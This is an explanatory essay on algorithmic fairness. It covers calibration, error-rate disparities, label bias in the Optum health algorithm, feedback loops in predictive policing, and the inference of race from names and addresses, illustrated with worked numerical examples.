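| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
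| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since every row averages 80%, but not by sex, because the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no agreed solution. Adding more groups does not solve it, because only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group. For any other predictor, one can define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. The problem does not arise in Hedden's example because the people in it have no characteristics apart from a coin and a room.

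Hu agrees that calibrated scores mean the same thing on average for each race, but thinks this offers little reassurance to an individual who wanted to know that her own score was sound. Hu also doesn't accept that a miscalibrated score shows unfair treatment because of race. A model that combines dozens of features does not first identify someone as Black and then score her on that basis, and a group statistic can't show which of the groups she belongs to, if any, explains the error.

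This seems to show that calibration can't serve as a guarantee to individuals. It is a much weaker objection to using calibration as a warning sign, which Hu leaves open. If a lender's scores are too low for one race and it uses a single cut-off, it holds the races to different standards of actual risk, on average. That is worth knowing whatever Emily's true risk is.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects for a different reason: calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. If a professor's exam measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's, whether the men have a complaint depends on the direction of the errors, which may give them higher marks than they deserve. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) goes further and rejects calibration as a requirement, arguing that people do not regard its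 absence in ordinary hiring as unfair bias and that software should be held to the same standard.

Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, proposes a weaker condition called base rate tracking, which says that differences between groups' average scores should mirror differences between their base rates. Hedden's coins satisfy it because the average score is 0.5 in both rooms, and any score that is calibrated within groups will satisfy it. Some miscalibrated scores also satisfy it. Eva's example, as Hu reports it, is a model that predicts a 5% risk for drivers with good credit and 10% for drivers with bad credit. Among old drivers, the true rates are 2.5% and 5%. Among young drivers, the true rate is 3.75% regardless of credit. With equal numbers in each category, both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and a true rate of 3.75%, and Eva judges the model fair to both.

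Hu doubts that many people would agree. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver who is 50% riskier, and giving old drivers with bad credit a score that is too low for their risk hardly makes up for that. The model also sorts young drivers by a feature that has nothing to do with their accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions the intuition behind base rate tracking, because fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences in risk. For example, airports screen everyone's bags, although some travellers are much more likely than others to carry something forbidden.

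### One threshold for people of equal risk

The same feature that distinguished Hedden's rooms also affects loans. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true risk of default and, like Alicia's lender, refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. There are 1,000 applicants of each race, and each applicant's risk is either 4% or 20%.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 4% risk, approved | 500, of whom 20 default | 750, of whom 30 default |
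| 20% risk, refused | 500, of whom 100 would default | 250, of whom 50 would default |
| Base rate | 12% | 8% |
| False positive rate | 400/880 = 45.5% | 200/920 = 21.7% |
| False negative rate | 20/120 = 16.7% | 30/80 = 37.5% |

Among people who would repay, Black applicants are twice as likely as white applicants to be refused, even though the lender treats applicants with the same risk the same way. This is called inframarginality. The threshold directly affects only marginal applicants, those whose risk is close to 10%, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold. Error rates therefore depend on the shape of each group's risk distribution as well as on how the lender treats people.

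False positive rates also depend on who applies. If another 1,000 Black people with a 4% risk applied and got loans, the Black false positive rate would fall to 400/1,840, or 21.7%, exactly the white rate, even though the lender's decisions about the original applicants would be the same.

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their colleagues conclude that fairness depends on how a system treats marginal cases. As Hedden explains their view, the least suspicious Black person whom a model flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. A lender could equalize false positive rates by approving about 261 of the 500 riskier Black applicants, but it would then be refusing every white applicant with the same 20% risk, and those applicants could fairly ask why. This is a strong argument against defining fairness as equal error rates, and against requiring equal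 error rates whenever the risk estimates are good.

Risk estimates are often poor, and they can be worse for one group. Suppose that 250 of the 500 Black applicants with a score of 20% really have a 4% risk and the other 250 have a 36% risk, but the lender's data doesn't distinguish them. The scores are still calibrated by race and the threshold is still the same for everyone. But because the lender can't identify all 750 Black applicants whose true risk is 4%, it now refuses 250 of them, while it refuses none of the white applicants with that risk. The usual false positive rates are the same as before, so they would not reveal the change. It does violate Grant's revised equalized odds, and he calls the underlying problem "evidentiary unfairness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he has in mind people from poor neighbourhoods who would in fact repay or stay out of trouble, but who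 lack the features that would let them prove it.

Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias amount to departures from profit maximisation, so they build in the decision maker's interests and leave out those of disadvantaged groups. The single-threshold test is a good example, because a lender with accurate scores that cared only about money would pass it without anyone asking how the refusals affect people. Kasy would rather measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare.

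### Equal concern, and error rates as evidence

The strongest arguments for paying attention to error rates do not define fairness by them. Hellman starts from the fact that decision makers must choose which mistakes to risk. Airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one attacker, whereas criminal courts, on Blackstone's maxim, should let ten guilty people escape rather than convict one innocent person. A court would clearly discriminate if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for Black ones. A tool that risks false positives for one race and false negatives for the other seems to do the same. In the Broward counts, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

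Hellman then concedes that the appearance can mislead, for the reason Corbett-Davies and Goel give. In the loan table, the same ratio is 2.7 for Black applicants and 0.6 for white applicants, although the lender applies one threshold and weighs the two mistakes identically for everyone. So an unequal ratio does not constitute unfairness. She thinks it is still a reason to find out whether the data are accurate and whether the difference in base rates results from an earlier injustice. Better data cost money, and the disparity is a reason to spend it. This is the clearest example of a disparity serving as a warning sign, and it depends on history. A similar gap between two arbitrary groups, "the Greens and the Blues", would not raise the same suspicion.

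The legal scholar Aziz Huq would ask whether a risk tool leaves Black people as a whole better off, including those it does not score. Much violent crime is between people of the same race, so a tool that wrongly detains some Black defendants might also protect Black victims. Hellman answers with the example of an exam that gives well-prepared men worse marks than they have earned. Unprepared men who never sat the exam benefit, because they face less competition for jobs. It would be odd to tell the prepared men that this benefit made their marks fair. Her answer is sound on fairness between the people who are scored. Whether a court should use the tool at all is a broader question, and Hellman agrees that benefits to others are morally relevant to it.

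Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that unfairness lies in the decision maker's attitudes, specifically in unequal concern for people from different groups, which shows up as unequal thresholds. Suppose a lender regards a default as nine times as bad as turning away someone who would have repaid. It should refuse anyone whose risk is above 10%, the point at which the expected loss from lending (0.1 × 9) equals the expected loss from refusing (0.9 × 1). If the lender minds only half as much about turning away a Black applicant who would have repaid, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 5.3% for Black applicants.

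Error rates are an unreliable guide to this kind of unfairness. They can differ between groups when concern is equal, as in the loan table, and they may not change when concern becomes unequal. If that table's lender adopted the 5.3% threshold for Black applicants, its decisions would stay the same, because nobody in the table has a risk between 5.3% and 10%. An auditor who suspected a double standard would need to find applicants in that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Babic and Johnson King therefore treat an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as only prima facie evidence.

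Equal concern does not always favour a single threshold, either. The philosopher Robert Long argues that a decision maker should weigh the harm from errors equally across groups, and that if an error harms one group more, the threshold should reflect it. If a wrongful refusal did 1.5 times as much harm to Black applicants, perhaps because they had fewer other lenders to turn to, the calculation would put their threshold at about 14.3%. Long and Corbett-Davies would therefore disagree about a lender with perfect information. No fairness metric can settle their disagreement, which is about whether people with the same risk but different amounts to lose are in the same position.

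Lazar and Stone focus on how well a model works for each group. They argue that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Their reason is partly that people have long built tools, from medical research to computer vision, with advantaged groups as the norm. These tools work worse for everyone else, which helps sustain the disadvantage. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that struggles with dark skin, partly because cameras use light skin as the norm. They think the wrong is greater when the organisation behind the model is more powerful.

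This is a definition of sorts, but it does not require equal performance. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that even models that perform as well as possible for every subgroup will not generally perform equally well, because the subgroups' data differ. Lazar and Stone object to worse performance for a subgroup only if someone could have avoided it. To find out whether it was avoidable, a developer has to try to build a better model. Blattner and Nelson did roughly this for credit scores, and their results suggest that the remedy there is better data.

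Lazar and Stone say that an innocent statistical cause, such as inframarginality, mitigates the injustice, and that training on an unjust past makes it worse. It is unclear what they should say when both are true. The two groups in the loan table have different error rates because their risk distributions differ, but past discrimination could have caused that difference. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a related difficulty by comparing two algorithms that track crime patterns, spread harm unevenly across groups and operate under structural injustice. The algorithms nevertheless seem morally different, and the paper argues that no existing theory, including predictive justice, can fully explain why.

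### Metrics as design constraints

A company may still want a numerical target, but its developers may then look for the easiest way to meet it. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) applies the old warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and argues that fairness measures are especially vulnerable. The lender in the loan table could equalise its false positive rates by refusing about 227 white applicants whose risk is only 4%. This would make no Black applicant better off, and it would remove a gap that might have led someone to examine the data.

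Hedden thinks the algorithm is often the wrong place to intervene. He compares it to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but cost poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could add complicated exemptions, or it could keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. Likewise, a government could leave an accurate risk score alone and change the consequences attached to it, or address the conditions that produce the risk. Hedden accepts that such changes may be politically impossible, and that the people who design algorithms rarely control taxes or criminal justice. In some of these cases he sees good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm, but he thinks it highly unlikely that the right aim would be to satisfy a simple statistical criterion.

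Lazar and Stone are more willing to give engineers a duty of their own, but they don't want engineers to adjust predictions to bring about the society they prefer, since that could bypass democratic decisions. They suggest testing a model's performance across a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson would instead change what happens to defendants with high-risk scores, giving them support and opportunities rather than jail. Hellman agrees that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants would then be much less of a worry.

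## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which errors mattered, but both counted defendants as reoffenders if the police arrested them again. All the error rates and predictive values in their dispute therefore compare COMPAS's predictions with police records. Like any metrics that check predictions against outcomes, they depend on the records being equally accurate for each group.

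### Two explanations for the same arrests

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants behave in the same way. In each group, half are young and have a 60% chance of committing another offence, and half are older and have a 20% chance. Police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, so they catch 75% of the Black offenders but 50% of the white ones. They never arrest an innocent person. A developer trains a model to predict arrest from age and postcode. The city is segregated, so a person's postcode reveals their race.

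| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 500 people, 300 offenders, 225 arrests | 500 people, 300 offenders, 150 arrests |
| Score of the young | 225/500 = 0.45 | 150/500 = 0.30 |
| Older | 500 people, 100 offenders, 75 arrests | 500 people, 100 offenders, 50 arrests |
| Score of the older | 75/500 = 0.15 | 50/500 = 0.10 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated to arrests within each group. But if they are read as predictions of offending, Black defendants appear 1.5 times as likely to offend as white defendants who behave identically. A judge who detained everyone scoring above 0.4 would jail half of the Black defendants and none of the white ones.

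Biased arrest records also distort error rates. With a cut-off of 0.25, the judge would detain the young half of each group, and the false positive rate based on actual offending would be 200/600, or 33.3%, for both. An auditor who had only arrest records would also count detained offenders whom the police didn't catch as false positives. Because the police missed more white offenders, the auditor would get 275/700 (39.3%) for Black defendants and 350/800 (43.8%) for white defendants, and might conclude that the tool was harsher on white people.

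This is label bias, a difference between groups in how well the recorded target reflects what the decision maker cares about. The judge cares about offences, but the target is arrests. No analysis of the table's scores and arrests could expose the problem, because every arrest count, score and metric would be the same if police caught 75% of offenders in both groups and white defendants offended less, at rates of 40% among the young and 13% among the older. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl and colleagues point out that a model can predict recorded outcomes accurately and still systematically misjudge a group, and that nobody can detect this from the recorded data without knowing how the bias arose.

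### Health costs in place of health needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did have outside evidence when they examined a widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, named its maker as the health-services company Optum. Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software like this to find the patients who need them most.

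The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

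The score was close to calibrated as a forecast of costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the model only against costs, its own target, would have found little wrong.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

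The explanation is that Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including trouble with transport or childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but the study did not separate them. Whatever the reason, if equally sick Black patients cost less, an accurate prediction of cost will understate their need.

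To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same features, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted.

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
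| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. The larger increase reported in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

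Morse reported that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. Doctors at this hospital had a say in who enrolled, but their choices changed the racial makeup of the program only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health among them had been picked.

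When the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and the company began working to put such improvements into a future version. But this was one company's product, and predicting cost was standard across the industry. Five years later, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024), a review of seven disputed health algorithms, still gave the use of spending to measure need as its example of label bias.

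### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital had a cost figure for every patient, but Alicia's lender sees repayment only from the people it approved. An employer likewise sees job performance only for the people it hired, and a court sees later conduct only for the defendants it released. Outcomes recorded only for the people selected are called selective labels, and they can mislead even when every recorded outcome is correct.

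It is not obvious in which direction biased lending records mislead. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants have files that look the same, and 20 in each group would default. Loan officers approve all the white applicants, and 20 default. They ask only the Black applicants for personal references, keep no record of doing so, and approve the 50 with the best references, of whom 5 default. The lender's records now show a default rate of 20% for white borrowers and 10% for Black borrowers. A model trained on these records with access to race would underestimate the risk of Black applicants in general, because past discrimination held Black borrowers to a stricter standard. The discrimination also hurt 35 refused applicants who would have repaid, but they do not appear in the data.

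Pfohl and colleagues show when this kind of selection is harmless. If the lender's choice depends only on race and on features in the model, the borrowers with a given file still represent all applicants of their race with that file, and the best model for each group stays accurate for all applicants in that group. The officers in the example broke this condition by using references, which predict default and are not in the file. An auditor who compared error rates or calibration only among borrowers would not notice the problem.

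### Decisions that create the next round of data

Label bias and selective labels can both affect a dataset that nobody ever updates. Feedback occurs when decisions made with a model generate the data for its next round of training. The usual example is predictive policing, and in particular PredPol, a program that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed from a model of earthquake aftershocks. PredPol estimates the crime rate in area r at time t as

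λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the area's baseline rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the estimate, and θ and ω set how large the rise is and how fast it fades. A police department sends officers to the areas with the highest estimates. If they find offences there that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the new records raise those areas' estimates, and the department sends officers back.

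*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a national health survey estimates drug use independently of the police. Applied to a synthetic population with Oakland's demographics, the survey implied that drug use was fairly even across the city. But in police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on these records for each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

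That result is label bias, and it would hold even if the algorithm ran for only one day. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap between predicted crime rates in targeted areas and those elsewhere then grew steadily. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols uncovered extra crime, but not whether they do.

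PredPol told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answered a related objection, that the real system uses crime reports and not arrests, by saying that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so Oakland's drug records depend more on where officers patrol than its burglary records would.

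Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show how much this matters. They imagine one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

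If crime is equally common in both places, the long-run share of each colour depends on luck and on the starting balls, and the system never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

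When the numbers of balls are equal, B's chance of getting the next one is 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. Once B has 52.4% of the balls, that chance rises to 54.8%, because B now gets more visits as well as having more crime per visit. B's share of the balls keeps rising towards 100%.

Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues compared two Oakland neighbourhoods, the one with the most recorded drug incidents and one chosen at random. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 61% of the patrols. When only incidents discovered by officers counted, it received all of them. When reported and discovered incidents counted equally, their formula gives it about 66%, only five percentage points too high. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with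 Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. The loop should therefore usually be mild for burglary but could be severe for drug possession.

A simple repair is to discard some of the crimes the officer discovers. If the officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B, the department discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those in B, which leaves counts proportional to the true rates. In the simulations this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right answer, though only on the assumption that residents everywhere report crime equally often.

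That assumption is doubtful. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which people's willingness to report crime depended heavily on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues used each district's own rates of victimisation and reporting. Districts where victims seldom called the police got fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted. The simulation did not include patrols, so this label bias arose without feedback, and it would have harmed residents by denying them protection.

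### Whether the loop happens in practice

A randomised trial in Los Angeles comes closest to a field test. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day was randomly assigned to either the algorithm or a human analyst, and officers received a map of twenty small target areas without knowing which had chosen them. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the target areas, arrests and crimes were both roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, and arrests per crime did not rise significantly in any division.

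The trial is decent evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but weaker evidence about feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so additional arrests would not have fed directly back into it. Days using the algorithm were interleaved with days using the analysts' maps, so any effect of the patrols on crime records could also have influenced those maps. The researchers say they could not tell whether arrests were biased to begin with, and they are pessimistic about systems that use arrests or discretionary offences as inputs. The Markup (2021) notes that the study came from PredPol's founders.

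The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties from 2018 to 2021. Neighbourhoods with more predictions had more Black and Latino residents and fewer white residents. Yet in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. If the predictions had led officers to make many more arrests, arrest rates should have been higher on days with predictions. Officers may have ignored the software, but nearly every department refused to release records of how officers responded to it.

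The racial skew in the predictions is well documented, but there is little evidence that the predictions lead to extra recorded crime, which the feedback loop requires. Traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with high past crime, can also produce a loop, as it did when Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was more accurate and less biased over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

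### Telling a recording gap from a real one

A common reply is that some recorded gaps reflect real differences, and that "correcting" them does harm. For example, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates diabetes risk from a national health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests, so its figures don't depend on whose doctor suspected the disease. It estimates that 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients have enough risk to benefit from screening. A clinic that attributed the gap to bad records and screened 85% of each group would miss Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5%, even though screening is worthwhile from 1.5%. It would also screen white patients whose risk is too low for screening to be worthwhile.

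To start telling the explanations apart, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting one group so that its mix of features matches the other's, then comparing performance again. In the earlier example of a lender that knew everyone's true risk, the false positive rate was 45.5% for Black applicants and 21.7% for white applicants. Reweighting the white applicants to match the Black applicants' mix of risks raises the white rate to 45.5% and closes the gap.

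The same procedure does not close the gap in the arrest example, because the two groups already have the same mix of ages. The auditor learns that people of the same age have different recorded outcomes depending on race. Either their behaviour differs or the police record it differently, and the auditor needs a measure from outside the police to determine which.

Victim surveys are one such measure, since they ask about crimes whether or not anyone reported them. The US has a large one, but Lum and Isaac point out that it yields national estimates and can't reveal bias in one city's records. Victim surveys are also little use for offences without a victim, so Lum and Isaac used a survey of drug users. Some drug users lie in health surveys, but drug users have much stronger reasons to hide from the police. Where no survey exists, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities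 in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's crime records with those of areas that otherwise look similar. Auditors can use an unusual profile to decide where to investigate, but the paper warns that such a profile is not an estimate of missing crime.

In medicine, blood tests and similar measurements are harder to distort than spending or diagnoses, but the records only include results for patients whose doctors ordered the tests. Suppose that 10% of Black patients and 10% of white patients with a certain symptom have a disease, and doctors test 30% of the Black patients and 60% of the white patients. The records will then show the disease in 3% of the Black patients and 6% of the white patients. An auditor could detect this bias by comparing testing rates among patients with the same symptom, and could measure how much disease the records miss by testing a random sample of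 the untested patients.

This problem could also affect Obermeyer's results, because a count of chronic illnesses includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the real gap in need was larger than the study found. The laboratory results could overstate the gap if doctors tested only the sicker Black patients. The diagnoses and the laboratory results agree, which is reassuring.

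Randomness also helps with selective labels and feedback. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who went to a random neighbourhood each day would learn the true crime rates. A lender could similarly approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them would default. Courts can hardly do the same, because they would have to release dangerous defendants.

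Sometimes better measurement won't settle whether a target is biased, because people disagree about what the model should predict. Coots, Linn and colleagues give an example from lung cancer screening, where some models predict a person's risk of the disease and another predicts how many years of life screening would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and geography, so a model of years gained may give them lower priority than a model of cancer risk would. A hospital that wants to save as many years of life as possible could consider years gained the right target, while one that wants to find the people most likely to have cancer would consider it biased.

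## Racial categories, proxies and race-blind algorithms

Every comparison between racial groups relies on data about each person's race, which can be as unreliable as the data on outcomes. ProPublica's racial labels came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classified defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "Other". When Hanna, Denton and colleagues looked into how the office assigned these labels for *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), one of the ProPublica reporters told them he did not know. Police may ask people their race, copy it from a state record or judge by looking, and the same person's recorded race can differ between records in one jurisdiction. A "Black defendant" in the COMPAS dispute may therefore be someone who described himself as Black or whom an officer took to be Black.

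### How race gets into data

Self-reported race depends on the options a form offers, and official categories change. The US censuses of 1870 and 1880 had a category for "mulatto", the 1890 census added "quadroon", and by 1930 any known African ancestry made a person "Negro". Since 2000 people have been able to mark more than one race. Observers' guesses also have problems. In a 1999 US kidney study, staff assigned patients' race by skin colour, and the analysis counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other patients as white.

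Researchers on fairness rarely discuss these choices. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers from the field's main conference that dealt with race, covering 2018 to 2020. Only 24 used specific racial categories, and those 24 used 14 different sets. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and white. None of the sets matched the census. Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice, and some reasons were technical, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups. One paper had no data on any sensitive trait, so it used the first yes-or-no column in its dataset instead.

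Only three of the 24 papers explained how they handled people of more than one race. One gave them a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one left them out. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants, 405 of 900 Black applicants, and 130 of 200 applicants who are both. The ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.75 if an auditor leaves out the last group and 0.81 if the auditor counts them as Black. An auditor who doesn't disclose this choice can report whichever ratio they prefer.

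Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, object to treating racial labels as plain facts about people. In their view, race is a status that institutions and other people assign, and the US categories arose as a way of ranking people. They want datasets to record who classified each person, when and in what circumstances. They also argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality around it, while one that uses race, even to correct unfairness, reinforces the categories. To avoid both problems, they propose software that looks for groups of people who live or socialise apart, based on features such as appearance, class and ancestry. Developers would then apply fairness corrections to those groups without using racial labels.

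Hanna and colleagues accept the criticism but reject the remedy. They argue that race still shapes how people treat each other, that groups derived from housing patterns may be of little use for studying courts or schools, and that people would interpret the new groups as races anyway. Their reply seems right for audits. If a loan officer turns away people he takes to be Black, an auditor needs to know whom he took to be Black. An observer's guess may be a better label for that purpose than self-report, which is a good reason to record where each label came from.

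### Guessing race from a name and an address

Alicia's lender may not ask about her race, so an auditor has to infer it. The usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Meta has used a version to reduce racial bias in how it delivers advertisements, and *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes one for LinkedIn's members. The formula, as given in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), is

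Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(surname | race) × Pr(race | place)

Suppose 40 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 10 in every 10,000 white Americans have Alicia's surname, and her neighbourhood is 30% Black and 70% white. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighbourhood gives 0.0040 × 0.30 = 0.0012 for Black and 0.0010 × 0.70 = 0.0007 for white. Dividing each by their sum gives a 63% chance that she is Black. If she moved to a neighbourhood that was 10% Black and 90% white, the estimate would fall to 31%.

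These probabilities can be wrong. The census lists only surnames that at least 100 people share, which leaves out many minority surnames. The formula also assumes that among people of one race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that this assumption is false in the United States and biases the results for some minority groups. For example, the formula counts Vietnamese and Indian families together as Asian, so the assumption would fail if they tended to live in different places.

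Even accurate racial probabilities can distort a measured disparity. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two neighbourhoods. BISG correctly gives everyone in the first an 80% chance of being Black and everyone in the second a 20% chance. The lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants wherever they live, so it approves 480 people in the first neighbourhood and 570 in the second. The standard method counts each person as partly Black and partly white, in proportion to the probabilities. It estimates the Black approval rate as (0.8 × 480 + 0.2 × 570) / 1,000 = 49.8% and the white rate as 55.2%. The measured gap is 5.4 percentage points, but the true gap is 15.

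*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) attributes the error to the standard method's assumption that race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. A lender that discriminates by race violates that assumption. If this lender had instead ignored race and approved 48% of everyone in the first neighbourhood and 57% in the second, the auditor would have seen the same 480 and 570 approvals, but the estimate of 5.4 points would have been correct.

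The paper's method assumes instead that among people of the same race and place, surname is unrelated to approval. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, applicants with one surname have a 90% chance of being Black and an approval rate of 46.5%, while applicants with another surname have a 40% chance and a rate of 54%. The 50-point difference in the chance of being Black corresponds to a 7.5-point difference in approval, which implies a 15-point gap between Black applicants and others. This estimate would be wrong if surnames were linked to approval in some other way, for example because some are more common in wealthy families.

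### When a proxy amounts to discrimination

The auditor deliberately used Alicia's surname and address as proxies for race, but a lender's model can use proxies without anyone intending it. In the broad sense, a proxy is any feature that carries some information about race. Nearly everything in her application does, including her income, so this definition doesn't identify which features are wrong to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several narrower accounts of proxies.

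On one account, a feature is a proxy for race only if someone uses it in order to select people by race. The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way about sex in 1979, when it upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans. Almost all veterans were men, but the court saw no evidence that legislators had adopted the preference to keep women out. This account is hard to apply to machine learning because a model can find and use such a feature without its developer knowing.

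Another account asks whether the feature predicts the outcome only because of its link with race. If so, allowing it would defeat the purpose of banning race. For postcodes and loans, the condition is

Pr(default | race, postcode) = Pr(default | race)

Suppose 12% of Black borrowers and 8% of white borrowers default, wherever they live. A postcode that is 80% Black then has a default rate of 11.2%, and one that is 20% Black has a rate of 8.8%. A race-blind model would rate people in the first postcode as riskier, even though a Black borrower there is no riskier than a Black borrower in the second.

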